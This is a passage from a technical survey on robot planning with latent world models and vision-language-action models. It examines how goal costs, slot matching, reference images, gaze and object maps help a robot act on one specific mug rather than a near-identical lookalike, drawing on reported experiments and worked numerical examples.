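Planning further ahead solves the problem here only because the encoding preserves some difference between the two mugs, and because the right mug still matches its photograph. If the right mug's handle has turned and that adds 0.12 to its goal cost, the lookalike has the lower goal cost even when the agent can move either mug to the exact spot.

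A short horizon can also make a tiny head start decisive. If the planner can bring the lookalike no closer than 20 cm, it will prefer the lookalike when the right mug would end more than about 20.2 cm away, since $\sqrt{20^2 + 9} \approx 20.2$. If the L1 distance that V-JEPA 2-AC uses rose linearly to 1.0 at 10 cm and added 0.09 for the wrong mug, a head start of 0.9 cm would be enough at any distance.

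Real distances don't follow such simple curves. When a planner compares images patch by patch, the cost may stop rising once the mug no longer overlaps its place in the goal image. The planner also can't compare the marks on the mug with those in the goal image until the mug covers roughly the same patches in both. A team therefore needs to measure the curve for its own encoder.

### Information that the distance barely uses

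Hu, Dubost and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Geometry Matters for Planning with JEPA World Models*, prove that information can be perfectly readable from an embedding and have almost no effect on distance. They define the metric leverage of a direction in the embedding as its average contribution to squared distance. If the embedding's value along that direction has variance $\lambda$, the squared difference between two independent images along it averages $2\lambda$. Multiplying the value by $\alpha$, where $0 < \alpha < 1$, multiplies this contribution by $\alpha^2$, but a classifier can recover the original value by dividing by $\alpha$.

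In their construction, an embedding has $n$ independent, normally distributed numbers. If one of them carries the information of interest at scale $\alpha$ and the others have variance 1, the correlation between squared latent distance and squared difference in that information is

$$\rho=\left(1+\frac{n-1}{\alpha^4}\right)^{-1/2}$$

With 192 numbers and $\alpha=0.3$, the correlation is about 0.007, even though the information can be recovered exactly.

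Hu and colleagues found a milder version of this gap in LeWorldModel (LeWM), a small world model that learns its encoder and predictor together. On Push-T, where a disc pushes a T-shaped block into place, a linear probe recovered 92% of the variance in their positions and the block's angle, but the rank correlation between latent distance and the difference in those variables was 0.13. For DINO-WM, which plans with frozen DINOv2 patch features, the correlation was 0.70, although the probe recovered slightly less of the variance (87%).

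Their remedy, SCALE, adds a term to LeWM's training. It samples 4,096 pairs of frames at each step, computes the latent distance $x$ and the task-state distance $y$ for each pair, and minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{corr}=1-\mathrm{corr}(x,y)$$

The planner itself stays the same. For comparison, the team trained a version called Aux, which learns to predict the same state variables but has no term for distance. The table shows rank correlations and planning success with one of the two search methods they tested. Each success rate averages two training runs and five search budgets:

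| Task | Correlation: LeWM | Aux | SCALE | Success: LeWM | Aux | SCALE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T | 0.13 | 0.18 | 0.77 | 63.9% | 69.1% | 68.3% |
| Reacher | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.53 | 78.8% | 80.0% | 81.4% |
| Cube | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.56 | 64.3% | 68.4% | 70.8% |
| Two-Room | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.77 | 82.5% | 83.3% | 92.7% |
| PointMaze | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.80 | 80.9% | 78.7% | 83.4% |

Aux hardly changed the correlations, so making state easier to read didn't by itself give it more weight in the distance. But Aux did slightly better than SCALE on Push-T, and large increases in correlation often raised success by only a few points. Correcting the distance is worthwhile, but prediction and search can still limit the planner.

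The robot's arm often outweighs the object in the goal cost. Sakib, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon Planning with Latent World Models via Graph Anchors*, measured this in Meta-World, a set of simulated robot tasks. They placed the hand and the object independently, in 30 arrangements per task, and compared the goal cost when only the hand was wrong, by 5 cm, with the goal cost when only the object was wrong, by just enough to fail the task. On nine object tasks, the hand error produced a goal cost about 2 to 14 times as high with DINOv2, SigLIP and V-JEPA 2 features. With CLIP, the ratio ranged from 1 to 16. In the DINOv2 features, patches showing the robot filled about half the image but accounted for 72% to 79% of the squared distance.

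This imbalance made planning fail. Even with the simulator as a perfect predictor, planning with the standard cost solved none of 72 episodes in which the robot had to move an object, although a linear readout from the same features could locate the object accurately enough for success. If the cost gives too little weight to whether the mug has moved, it will probably give too little weight to a chip in the rim too.

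Sakib and colleagues solved 65 of the 72 episodes by replacing the final goal image with a frame 20 steps ahead in a recorded demonstration of the same episode. When the hand follows the recorded route, the object moves as it did in the recording. But the hand would pick up whichever mug stood where the recorded one had been, as it would with V-JEPA 2-AC's sub-goal images.

### Two mugs that have changed places

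Suppose the goal image shows the user's mug on the left of a shelf and the lookalike 20 cm to its right, but somebody has since swapped them. If the encoder gives both mugs the same embedding when they are in the same pose, the current view and the goal image also have the same embedding. The distance between them is then zero under any measure, so the planner leaves the mugs swapped.

An encoder that separates the mugs by 0.09 gives the swap a cost of 0.18, or 0.09 for each place. This may still be too small. To reverse the swap, the robot has to take one mug out of its place and put it down elsewhere, which could raise the cost by 1.0 or more before it ends 0.18 lower than it started. A planner that looks only a few movements ahead will leave both mugs alone, because that gives the lowest cost within those movements.

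Some world models represent objects separately instead of using a grid of patches. They divide a scene into slots, each a short embedding that ideally describes one object. Nazirjonov, Prasanna and colleagues (2026), in *Better Slots, Better Worlds*, set out two ways to compare $K$ predicted slots $\hat z_k$ with goal slots $g_k$. The first keeps their order:

$$J_{fixed}=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\|\hat z_k-g_k\|_2^2$$

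The second tries every pairing $\pi$ and keeps the cheapest:

$$J_{matched}=\min_{\pi}\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\|\hat z_k-g_{\pi(k)}\|_2^2$$

For the swapped mugs, suppose each slot holds a position in units of 10 cm and a number for the identifying marks. The goal slots are (0, 0.15) for the user's mug and (2, −0.15) for the lookalike. After the swap, they are (2, 0.15) and (0, −0.15). If slots are compared in a fixed order, each mug is 2 units from its goal, so the cost is (4 + 4) / 2 = 4. Matching pairs each mug with the goal slot for its current position, which lowers the cost to (0.09 + 0.09) / 2 = 0.09. Without the number for the marks, the matched cost would be zero.

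*Slot-MPC* (Spieler, Villar-Corrales and Behnke, 2026) uses the matched version because its encoder doesn't guarantee that slots appear in the same order in the current view and the goal image. Matching is sensible when the objects look different, because a wrong pairing then gives a high goal cost. With two similar mugs, matching can erase the difference the user cares about.

Keeping the slots in order helps only if the user's mug has the same slot in both images. Nazirjonov and colleagues use an encoder that keeps slots consistent through a video, but a goal photograph taken last week is not part of that video. An encoder that assigns slots by position would reproduce the swap problem. Their tests can't show whether a specific object would keep its slot across separate images, because the scenes contain clearly different things, such as a pusher and a block, or an arm and a cube. They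 changed the objects' colours to test robustness, but success on Push-T depended only on position and angle.

*Slot-JEPA* (Wen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) avoids having to match slots between the present view and the goal by using the same fixed set of 16 slots for both. Each slot describes some visual content, and a mask records where that content appears. The planner compares each slot's mask with its goal mask using a transport cost, which measures how far the mask would have to move to match the goal. This cost keeps rising with distance, whereas a patch-by-patch comparison gives almost the same cost whether two separate masks are 10 cm or 50 cm apart.

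For the swapped mugs, the cost is large if each mug has its own slot, because the swap moves both masks by 20 cm, but zero if one slot covers both mugs, because the swap leaves its mask unchanged. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that a slot can merge several objects. Their cost also gives more weight to slots whose masks differ between the reference view and the goal, and the minimum weight of 0.05 to slots whose masks hardly differ. A slot covering both swapped mugs would probably get the minimum.

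Slot-JEPA improved ordinary manipulation. It succeeded in 86.1% of 108 reaching, picking, rotating and placing cases, compared with 35.2% for a planner that used V-JEPA 2.1 patches. In the 30 placing cases, Slot-JEPA succeeded 23 times and the patch-based planner never did. The patch-based planner had one advantage, because the team gave it the true target position until the hand was within 30 cm. Part of Slot-JEPA's gain came from a new predictor, which raised the patch-based planner's success rate to 58.3% without any change to its goal cost.

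### Learning a better distance from experience

A team can keep its encoder and predictor frozen and train a small adapter network to adjust the distance. *Learning Latent Goal Costs for Visual World-Model Planning with an Expanding Curriculum* (Mylonas and Spyropoulos, 2026) does this with I-JEPA embeddings. The adapter slightly changes each patch embedding before the planner compares the prediction with the goal. At first it changes nothing, so planning begins with the ordinary distance.

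The planner then practises from starting points near the goal, where the ordinary distance usually works, and gradually moves further away. On successful routes, a later view should generally be closer to the goal than an earlier one. If $c_{late}$ and $c_{early}$ are the adjusted costs of two such views and $m$ is a chosen margin, the training loss is

$$\max\{0,\;m+c_{late}-c_{early}\}$$

In DotWall, where a ball has to pass through a doorway between two rooms, success rose from 27 to 49 of 50 cases. In the 23 cases where the wall blocked the straight path, it rose from 4 to 22. In PointMaze, a U-shaped maze, success rose from 41 to 48 of 50. Both versions used the same starts, goals, encoder and world model.

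None of the goal-cost experiments described here tested identity. The SCALE experiments involved positions, angles and the gripper, the I-JEPA adapter experiments involved the position of one ball, and the Slot-JEPA experiments involved reaching and moving objects. Sakib and colleagues compared hand and object positions. These experiments show that a goal cost can give too little weight to information in an embedding and that researchers can correct this, but not that the correction would make a robot choose the right mug.

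The same training could make identity count for less. If the adapter's success signal accepts either mug on the tray, the adapter will learn from every substitution as a success. Rewarding information about the robot's actions doesn't necessarily help either. *Learning World Models through Contrastive Identification of Actions* (Lee, Suh and Lee, 2026) describes a world model trained to work out which action produced each new view. This raised average success on five tasks from 51.5% to 60.8%. But two mugs of the same shape and weight respond to a push in the same way, so the printed pattern doesn't help the model identify the push.

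### Measuring identity against displacement and light

The shelf test in the previous section measures how often an encoder picks the wrong mug across varied views. To set the goal cost, a team also needs to know how much identity counts when everything else stays the same. It can find out with a fixed camera, some tape and the real mugs:

1. Tape an outline on the tray, park the arm and photograph the user's mug in the outline. This is the goal image.
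2. Remove the mug, put it back in the same pose and photograph it again. Repeat this ten times to measure ordinary variation.
3. Photograph every lookalike in the same outline, with its handle at the same angle. Repeat the set with other handle angles, since a mark may be visible from only one side.
4. Move the user's mug by 1, 2, 3, 5 and 10 cm, then return it and turn its handle by 15 and 30 degrees, taking a photograph each time.
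5. Return the mug to the outline and move only the arm by 5 cm.
6. Photograph the user's mug and the lookalikes in the outline under daylight, a warm lamp and dim light.
7. Calculate each photograph's distance from the goal image, using the planner's own resolution, encoder layer and distance.

Imaginary results for the mug example might look like this:

| Change from the goal image | Squared latent distance |
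|---|---|
| User's mug put back in the same pose | 0.02 |
| Nearest lookalike in the same pose | 0.09 |
| User's mug moved 3 cm | 0.09 |
| User's mug with its handle turned 30 degrees | 0.12 |
| User's mug under a warm lamp | 0.15 |
| User's mug in place, arm moved 5 cm | 0.60 |
| User's mug moved 10 cm | 1.00 |

The identity margin is 0.09 − 0.02 = 0.07. It is positive, so the encoder separates the mugs when their poses match. But a 3 cm displacement cancels this margin, and a turned handle more than cancels it.

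The lamp needs a different interpretation, because it shines on both mugs. Let $u$ be the change in the embedding when the lookalike replaces the user's mug, and $\ell$ the change when the lamp comes on. If the two changes simply add, the user's mug costs $\|\ell\|^2$ under the lamp and the lookalike costs $\|u+\ell\|^2$. The lookalike is cheaper only when

$$2\,u\cdot\ell<-\|u\|^2$$

The lamp therefore reverses the choice only if it shifts the embedding against $u$ by more than half the length of $u$. This could happen if the user's mug is white and the lookalike is slightly blue, since a warm lamp can make the blue mug look the way the white one does in a daylight photograph. A lamp that shifts the embedding in a direction unrelated to $u$ adds the same cost to both mugs. Step 6 therefore has to include the lookalikes.

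The team should then repeat the comparison with predicted embeddings, because the planner has only predictions of the future, not real photographs. It can record the robot moving each mug, run the predictor on the same movements and check whether the predicted views still separate the mugs. In Sakib and colleagues' experiments, a learned cost solved 68% of object episodes with perfect prediction but almost none with the learned predictor, which blurred the details of contact.

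### Correcting the cost

If the margin is positive but too small, the team can give more weight to the parts of the embedding that separate the mugs. Let $\Delta_{id}$ be the difference from the goal in those parts, $\Delta_{rest}$ the difference in everything else, and $w$ the added weight:

$$C=\|\Delta_{rest}\|^2+w\,\|\Delta_{id}\|^2$$

To keep the lookalike from having the lower goal cost until the right mug is 10 cm away, $w$ must be at least 1.0 / 0.09, or about 11. The weight also multiplies errors, so if turning the handle changes $\|\Delta_{id}\|^2$ by 0.02, the goal cost changes by 0.22. Testing a proposed weight on the photographs from step 4 shows whether it does more harm than good, but no weight can help if the encoder represents both mugs the same way.

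The learned methods could also set such weights, although nobody has shown that they work for this purpose. For the adapter, a team could add training pairs in which the right mug 5 cm off target must get a lower goal cost than the lookalike exactly on target. For SCALE, the team could add identity to the state variables. The Cube task has nine variables on equal scales, so adding identity as the tenth variable would supply only about a tenth of the target distance, and identity would need extra weight there too.

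The choice of what to emphasise can greatly affect success. In *World Models with Configurable Perception* (2026), a query specifies which parts of the scene the model should represent. Success on a two-room navigation task was 96% to 97% with the correct query. With mismatched queries, it averaged 46% at the lowest level of distraction and 31% at the sixth. This was also a navigation test, but it suggests that a model set to represent the wrong things would serve the user badly.

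Cropping removes irrelevant differences instead of reweighting them. If the arm accounts for 75% of the squared distance, leaving out its patches quadruples the share of everything else. A crop fixed on the tray doesn't change the balance between a 3 cm displacement and the wrong mug, because both lie inside it. Making the crop follow each mug shifts the balance toward identity by removing most of the displacement and enlarging the marks. But this also discards the position that the planner needs, so such a crop can only supplement the ordinary cost.

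For the grandmother's mug, a separate identity term is usually the better choice. Let $o(a)$ be the object that plan $a$ would move, and $D$ the distance between a close-up of that object and a reference image of the user's mug:

$$C(a)=\|\hat z(a)-z_g\|_2^2+\beta\,D(o(a))$$

A mug normally keeps its marks while the robot carries it, so the robot can calculate $D$ from real close-ups before planning, and the predictor doesn't have to preserve details such as a chip. Suppose $D$ is 0.1 for the user's mug and 0.6 for the lookalike, and the planner might have to leave the right mug as far as 40 cm from its goal. That displacement adds 16 to the goal cost. Since the two values of $D$ differ by 0.5, $\beta$ must exceed 16 / 0.5 = 32 to keep the planner from choosing the lookalike.

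The robot can also reject every plan that would move another mug to the goal, which removes the need to choose $\beta$. This rule suits a goal that no lookalike can satisfy. But under it, no reduction in distance can overturn a mistake in the close-up comparison. If the two values of $D$ are close, the robot should take another view or ask the user before it moves anything.

Whichever correction the team chooses, it still has to test the robot with both mugs on the table, because embeddings that predict distance better may not make the robot more successful. *The Objective Is the Bottleneck* (2026) compared three training objectives for a latent world model. The model whose embeddings best predicted spatial distance scored 0.99 on that measure and reached its goals 88% of the time, while another scored 0.82 and reached them 98% of the time. The most informative trials put the lookalike close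 to the goal and the user's mug far away, because the substitution condition is easiest to meet in that arrangement.

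## Telling the agent which object is meant

An identity term in the goal cost needs a reference to compare each mug with, and a rule against moving the wrong mug needs a way to identify the right one. The goal photograph gives little information for either, because it shows the mug once, from one side and often at a small size. The user can add information by describing the mug, teaching a model a name for it, supplying close-up pictures or pointing at it.

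Most experiments on these methods use a vision-language-action model (VLA), a network that outputs arm movements directly from camera images and a written instruction. V-JEPA 2-AC takes no written instruction and ranks candidate movements by latent distance alone. Extra information about the mug therefore helps such a planner only if it changes an embedding, how the planner scores plans, or which plans it can consider.

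### Describing the object in words

Lee, Mo and Han (2026), in *Bring My Cup! Personalizing Vision-Language-Action Models with Visual Attentive Prompting*, tested written descriptions on two VLAs, π0 and π0.5. They had GPT-5.1 write a short and a long description of each target object from its reference images, then added one or the other to the instruction. When a simulated robot had to select a particular leather bag from three bags, success rose from 33.6% to 52.4% with the short description and 52.0% with the long one. When it had to pick up a particular pen holder, success barely changed, from 8.5% to 8.9% and 9.1% respectively.

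One possible reason is that GPT-5.1 saw only the target, so it couldn't know which details set the target apart. Someone who owns both mugs would know to mention the chip. But in *Gaze2Act*, Zuo, Li and colleagues (2026) gave their text-only robot the most specific unambiguous description each scene allowed, such as "the red patterned cup with white lid". The robot still went for the right cup, bread or fruit in only 34% of 150 trials.

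A description takes almost no effort to write, but a planner without a text input can't use it directly. Another model would first have to find the described object in the camera image.

### A learned token

Language models process text in units called tokens and store an embedding for each one. Engineers can give a model a name for one particular cup by adding a new token and adjusting its embedding until it represents that cup.

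Lee and colleagues did this with PaliGemma, the vision-language model inside π0 and π0.5. They froze everything except the new token's embedding, which they trained on yes-or-no questions about whether the user's cup appeared in a picture. The pictures without the cup included the same lookalikes the robot would later face, which gave this method an unusual advantage. After training, the model answered more than 95% of held-out questions correctly for every object.

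The team then copied the embedding into the robot's VLA. The copying probably did little harm, because for about 99% or more of ordinary tokens, the nearest neighbour among the other model's embeddings was the same token. But the robot often took the wrong object. In pick-and-place tests on a real arm, it succeeded 18.8% of the time without help and at most 31.2% with either the learned tokens or the descriptions.

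Lee and colleagues examined which parts of the image the learned token attended to. Its attention often peaked on the right object at first, then drifted to a similar one as the arm and the view moved. In other episodes it stayed on the right object and the robot still failed. They suspect that the part of the VLA that generates movements mixes the token's signal with all the other image and text embeddings until little of it remains. This is only a hypothesis, but the result resembles what Hu and colleagues found in world models, where a probe could read information that hardly affected the planner's distance. A high score on recognition questions is therefore poor evidence that a robot will act on the right object.

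A learned token also needs a training run for every new object. *Ego* (Seifi, Gardier and colleagues) avoids this by asking a vision-language model to describe the object in a reference image, then storing the image embeddings that the model attended to most while writing the description. The model receives these embeddings whenever it has to recognise the object. The tests cover questions and captions, not robot control, so the gap between recognition and action could remain. Neither the learned token nor the stored embeddings could go straight into V-JEPA 2-AC, because its encoder uses a different embedding space.

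### Visual Attentive Prompting

Lee and colleagues' own method, Visual Attentive Prompting (VAP), leaves the VLA as it is and edits what it receives. The user supplies about five reference images of the cup, and no training follows. For the instruction "bring my cup", the method works like this:

1. Grounding DINO, a detector that finds objects by name, crops the cup out of each reference image. DINOv2 turns each crop into an embedding $z_k$.
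2. At the start of the task, the program takes the word "cup" from the instruction, and Grounding DINO draws a box around every cup in view.
3. DINOv2 turns the contents of each box into an embedding $e_i$. Each of the $K$ reference images votes for the box most similar to it, and the box with the most votes wins:

$$i^*=\arg\max_i\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathbb{1}\left[i=\arg\max_j\cos(e_j,z_k)\right]$$

4. If boxes tie, the one with the highest average similarity wins.
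5. SAM 2 traces the winning cup's outline and follows it from frame to frame.
6. The program lays a half-transparent red tint over the outlined cup and changes "my cup" to "the red cup". The VLA then carries out the edited instruction.

Voting limits the influence of a few misleading reference images. Suppose that, of five reference images, three give the right cup a similarity of 0.80 and a lookalike 0.78, while the other two show the handle from behind and give the right cup 0.60 and the lookalike 0.75. The right cup wins by three votes to two, although its average similarity is lower (0.72 against 0.77). In simulation, voting raised success only slightly over averaging, from 62.3% to 62.7% on a Google robot and from 80.6% to 83.5% on a WidowX arm.

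The vote has no option for "none of these". If the user's cup is in the dishwasher and another cup is on the table, the program will tint the other cup. Requiring a minimum similarity would reduce this risk, but the program would sometimes reject the right cup.

#### Tests with lookalikes

The real-robot test used a small SO-101 arm, three cameras and eight categories of object, including cups, slippers and pouches. Each scene held one target and two lookalikes, none of which the VLA had seen in training. To select the target, the robot had to point at it.

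| Real-robot task | VLA alone | With VAP |
|---|---|---|
| Selection, 80 trials | 30.0% | 80.0% |
| Pick and place, 80 trials | 18.8% | 58.8% |

Guessing among three objects would be right 33% of the time, so the unaided VLA's 30% is no evidence that it could tell the user's object from the others. The 80% result, from 80 trials, is compatible with a true rate of roughly 70% to 87%. Pick-and-place is harder because the robot must also grip the object and put it in the right place.

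The simulated tasks allow a comparison with the other methods. These are success rates for a selection of them:

| Simulated task | VLA alone | Short description | Learned token | VAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up the pen holder | 8.5% | 8.9% | 24.0% | 60.3% |
| Pick up the shaver | 0.0% | 0.0% | 8.3% | 71.3% |
| Place the owl figurine | 30.3% | 33.3% | 62.5% | 95.0% |
| Select the leather bag | 33.6% | 52.4% | 51.2% | 89.2% |
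| Select the cat figurine | 35.2% | 44.0% | 44.4% | 51.6% |
| Select the cup | 40.4% | 51.6% | 54.8% | 60.8% |

VAP performed best throughout, but it led by only six points on the cup. The distractors in its tests had to belong to the target's category but didn't have to match its make or colour, so the results may not carry over to near-identical mugs such as those in PerMultiSeg.

#### Why the tint needs the words

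Lee and colleagues tested the tint and the new wording separately:

| Input to the VLA | Google robot | WidowX |
|---|---|---|
| Tint only | 7.3% | 5.2% |
| New wording only | 15.8% | 18.8% |
| Both | 62.7% | 83.5% |

On the four WidowX tasks, the VLA averaged 22.5% with neither the tint nor the reworded instruction, so the tint alone lowered its average. Lee and colleagues explain that the VLA doesn't reliably use a mark when the instruction still says "my cup". The phrase "the red cup" directs it to the tinted object, but without the tint the scene may contain no red cup, or the wrong one.

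The shape and strength of the mark also affected success, as did the number of reference images. On the Google robot, marking a box around the object instead of its outline cut success from 62.7% to 33.9%, probably because the box also covered background and neighbouring objects. A very faint tint gave 22.5%. One reference image gave 45.6%, three gave 59.4%, and seven did no better than five.

Other teams train the robot to use marks. *VP-VLA* (2026) puts a crosshair on the target and adds a training loss for predicting the crosshair's coordinates, so that the network doesn't treat it as noise. According to *Continuous Conditioning of VLAs with Augmenting EMG and Visual Task Descriptors* (2026), MOO receives a mask of the target but not its name. Such training avoids the mismatch between tint and wording, but it requires robot demonstrations with marks.

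#### When the cameras disagree

VAP matches and tracks the object separately in each camera's view. If the arm hides the user's cup from one camera, VAP may tint a lookalike in that view while tinting the user's cup in the other two. Such conflicts accounted for about half of the failures on the real robot, or roughly 16% of all trials. In the other failures, VAP marked the right object but the robot mishandled it.

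With a single camera, marking the wrong object caused only 13% of failures on the Google robot and 21% on WidowX. That amounts to 4% to 5% of all episodes.

Lee and colleagues suggest choosing one object for all cameras by adding up how well the candidates match the reference images and how well they match each other across views. They haven't built this, and they warn that a wrong match between views could lead the system to choose the wrong object in every view.

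In another test, the robot had to put two people's objects into a bowl, one after the other, with two distractors for each. It repeated the matching after moving the first object, because that movement could have disturbed the scene. It put both objects in the bowl in 13 of 20 trials and handled a distractor in four.

VAP takes about 0.26 seconds to find the object at the start and 0.02 seconds per frame to follow it, while the VLA takes 0.20 seconds per step. Lee and colleagues point out that a team can also swap any of the vision models without retraining the robot. Patch matching would be a sensible replacement for DINOv2's whole-object embedding when mugs are nearly identical, because it scores better on PerMultiSeg.

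### Pointing by looking

A user who can see the mug can point it out instead of supplying pictures. In *Gaze2Act*, the user wears eye-tracking glasses and looks at the object. SAM 3 outlines that object in the view from the glasses and every candidate in the robot's view. The program averages the DINOv3 patch embeddings inside each outline and picks the candidate whose average is most similar to that of the object the user looked at. It then draws a contour around the chosen object and gives the robot's action network an extra embedding for the object's position and appearance.

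Zuo and colleagues compared this with RoboGround and ControlVLA, which use a written description to produce a mask. All methods ran on the same VLA, GR00T N1.5. Over ten tasks with 50 trials each, the robot went for the right object and completed the task at these rates:

| Input | Right object | Task completed |
|---|---|---|
| Detailed text | 33.6% | 24.2% |
| Text turned into a mask, RoboGround | 60.6% | 44.6% |
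| Text turned into a mask, ControlVLA | 68.0% | 46.4% |
| Gaze | 93.0% | 89.0% |

The same VLA did much better with text when another model first turned the text into a mask, so part of the difficulty is matching words to a place in the image. Gaze did better still, but it needs the glasses and a user present. It also needs robot demonstrations with marked targets, although the team added those marks afterwards without eye tracking. When the user changed targets mid-task, the robot succeeded in only 14 of 30 trials.

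Pointing could distinguish duplicates because it gives a location. If the user taps the lent key in the robot's own camera image, a copy hanging beside it doesn't matter. *Gaze2Act* loses some of this advantage because it matches the object from the user's view to the robot's by appearance. Two identical keys would get nearly the same score, so tapping the robot's image is safer.

### Dense Object Nets

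Robotics researchers were already choosing between categories and particular objects in 2018. *Dense Object Nets* (Florence, Manuelli and Tedrake, 2018) trained a network to give every pixel of an object a descriptor, a short embedding for that spot on the object's surface. A robot arm scanned an object with a depth camera from many angles and built a 3D model of the scene. This 3D model was used to find which pixels in two pictures showed the same physical spot, so nobody had to label them.

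If $D$ is the distance between two descriptors and $M$ is a chosen margin, the training loss is

$$\mathcal{L}=\frac{1}{N_m}\sum_{\text{matches}}D^2+\frac{1}{N_h}\sum_{\text{non-matches}}\max(0,\,M-D)^2$$

Here $N_m$ is the number of matching pairs, and $N_h$ is the number of non-matching pairs less than $M$ apart. The first term pulls together two views of the same spot, and the second pushes different spots apart.

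The choice of non-matches decides whether the descriptors are general or specific. When the team trained on several hats but compared pixels only within one scene at a time, the loss did not push the descriptors of different hats apart. The same part of each hat got a similar descriptor, and training on six hats was enough for this to hold for hats the network had never seen. To get object-specific descriptors, the team also sampled pixels from two different objects and counted each pair as a non-match. If $M$ is 0.5 and the descriptors of two mugs' handles are 0.1 apart, each pair of handle pixels adds $(0.5-0.1)^2=0.16$ to the sum, and the penalty disappears only when the descriptors are at least 0.5 apart.

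When a user clicked on a spot on one shoe, a robot using general descriptors could grasp the corresponding spot on other shoes. With specific descriptors, it could find one particular shoe in a pile and grasp it at the chosen spot. Florence and colleagues demonstrated these grasps but did not report a success rate, so the approach can work, but we don't know how often it does.

The team scanned each object or class four to ten times, for about 70 seconds per scan, and training then took about 20 minutes. A person had to swap the objects and record which object each scan showed. To distinguish the grandmother's mug from its lookalike, the team would need to scan both, and the training still wouldn't guarantee that the system could distinguish it from a third mug bought later. Keeping objects distinct without losing precision within each one also required descriptors with more numbers.

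### A map of individual objects

A robot that has to find a particular mug in a house can keep a record of each object it passes. *GOAT* (Chang, Gervet and colleagues, 2023) describes such a record, built for a Boston Dynamics Spot robot. When the robot detects an object, the program places it on a map. If the map already has an object of the same category in an overlapping place, the program adds the new picture to that object's entry; otherwise it starts a new one.

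Given a goal image, the program identifies the object's category and compares the image with every stored view of objects in that category. It uses SuperGlue, a network that matches small details between two pictures, then sends the robot to the object with the best-matching view. For a written goal, it compares CLIP embeddings instead.

The team tested the robot for 90 hours in nine homes, with more than 200 objects. The table gives success rates by type of goal:

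| System | Image | Description | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| GOAT | 86.4% | 68.2% | 94.3% |
| Goes to the nearest object of the category | 28.6% | 27.6% | 94.1% |
| Clears its memory after each goal | 59.4% | 45.3% | 76.4% |

The first two systems are almost equal on category goals but 58 points apart on image goals, so a test with only category goals would have missed the difference. *GOAT-Bench* (2024), a later benchmark for this kind of navigation, also found that methods with an effective memory reached their goals more efficiently.

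These figures give little evidence that a robot could tell apart two mugs on the same table. Chang and colleagues counted a trial as successful if the robot stopped within a metre of the right object, so a robot that chose a lookalike beside it would usually pass. Their matching also depended on background. In an offline test on recorded views, SuperGlue found the right object 95.2% of the time when the stored pictures included some background and 64.5% when they showed only the object. Background helps identify a bed, which stays in place, but is misleading for a mug that moves between rooms.

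The map could also mix up two similar mugs. If someone swaps them, the program finds a mug where it expects one and adds a picture of the wrong mug to the entry for the user's mug. However, unlike any image encoder, the map can tell identical keys apart if nobody moves them, because it stores which hook each one hangs on. It requires a depth camera, time to explore and reliable tracking of the robot's position. Success rose from 60% on the first goal in a home to 90% from the fifth onwards.

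### Training on tracking video

A vision-language model can also learn the general skill of finding an object from examples. In *Teaching VLMs to Localize Specific Objects from In-context Examples*, Doveh, Shabtay and colleagues (2024) trained models on videos in which people had already marked one object in many frames. The model receives a few frames with a name and a box around the object, then draws the box in another frame. They chose frames far apart in time so that the position, light and background would change.

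If the examples are labeled "tiger", the model can ignore the pictures and look for any tiger. The researchers therefore added copies of the data with invented names, such as "Charlie". The model then has to use the example pictures because the name doesn't reveal the category, according to MIT CSAIL's October 2025 announcement, *Method teaches generative AI models to locate personalized objects*.

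The score is the average overlap between the predicted and true boxes:

| Model | Before training | Real names | Real and invented names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL, 7 billion parameters | 31.8% | 31.0% | 43.3% |
| Qwen2-VL, 72 billion parameters | 34.2% | 48.0% | 55.8% |

For the smaller model, the whole improvement comes from the invented names. Using frames of one object from one video also worked better than mixing videos of different objects in the same category.

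These scores are weak evidence that a model can identify a specific object. One of the three test sets is PerSeg, where finding the right category is enough. On PDM, where pictures contain 4.2 objects on average, the larger trained model reached 43.7% with one example and 46.6% with two. The original models also date from 2024, and Seifi and colleagues report that recent models can recognise an object across several pictures without extra training.

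The model needs training only once, not for each object, but running a model with 72 billion parameters takes a lot of compute. Doveh and colleagues also limited the task to one target per picture. For the mug, such a model could replace the detector and the vote in VAP, since it produces a box directly.

### Using the chosen object in a latent planner

None of these experiments used a pointer to choose between lookalikes in a latent world-model planner. The last column below is therefore about what the methods could supply:

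| Method | What it needs | Main cost | Possible use in a planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed text | A description | Very little | A detector can turn it into a box |
| Learned token | Pictures of the object and its lookalikes | Training for each object | None without a text input |
| VAP | About five reference images | A detector, an encoder and a tracker | Supplies a mask |
| Gaze | Eye-tracking glasses and a user on the spot | Demonstrations with marks, if a VLA acts | Supplies a mask |
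| Dense Object Nets | Scans of the object and its lookalikes | About 20 minutes of training | Supplies a 3D point, or a new encoder with a new predictor |
| GOAT | A goal image or description, and a depth camera | Exploring the home | Supplies a location and stored views |
| Tracking-video training | A few pictures with boxes | One large training run | Supplies a box |

The simplest use of a mask or box is to filter the plans. For each candidate movement, a program can calculate where the fingers would close. With a depth camera, it can also locate the chosen mug and discard every plan that would grip something else. This requires no change to the encoder or predictor, but the arm could still push a mug by accident.

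Tinting could also work with the ordinary distance. The program would tint the mug in the goal image and the matching mug in the current view. In the earlier example, the planner preferred the lookalike once the user's mug was more than 3 cm from its place. If tinting raised the lookalike's cost from 0.09 to 0.64, that limit would rise to 8 cm. But the predictor learned from ordinary video and might lose the tint when it predicts the next view, so a team would first have to compare predicted and real embeddings of tinted mugs.

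A third possibility is to build the goal's embedding from a position instead of a photograph. Oberweger, Schwingshackl and Murschitz (2026), in *Does Latent Planning Survive Point Clouds?*, trained a small network $m$ that takes the current embedding $z_t$ and a target position $c$, and outputs the embedding that the scene should have when the object is there. Its training examples were pairs of moments from the same recording, $k$ steps apart:

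$$\mathcal{L}=\left\|m(c_{t+k},z_t)-z_{t+k}\right\|_2^2$$

In a simulated task with one cube, the best planner succeeded in about 83% of episodes with such a goal and 84% with a scan of the true goal state. Leaving out $z_t$ lowered one version's success rate by about ten percentage points, because the position of the cube doesn't determine the position of the arm.

This could help if a mug has chipped since the user photographed it, because the goal would come from the current scene. However, Oberweger and colleagues used point clouds, which record shape without colour, so two mugs that differ only in pattern would look the same. With two mugs on the table, the network would also need the chosen mug's current position, because the target position alone doesn't specify which mug it applies to. Training the network also requires recordings with known object positions. Object slots may not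 avoid these problems, because *Causal-JEPA* (2026) pairs them with goal slots by latent distance, which could override the user's choice.

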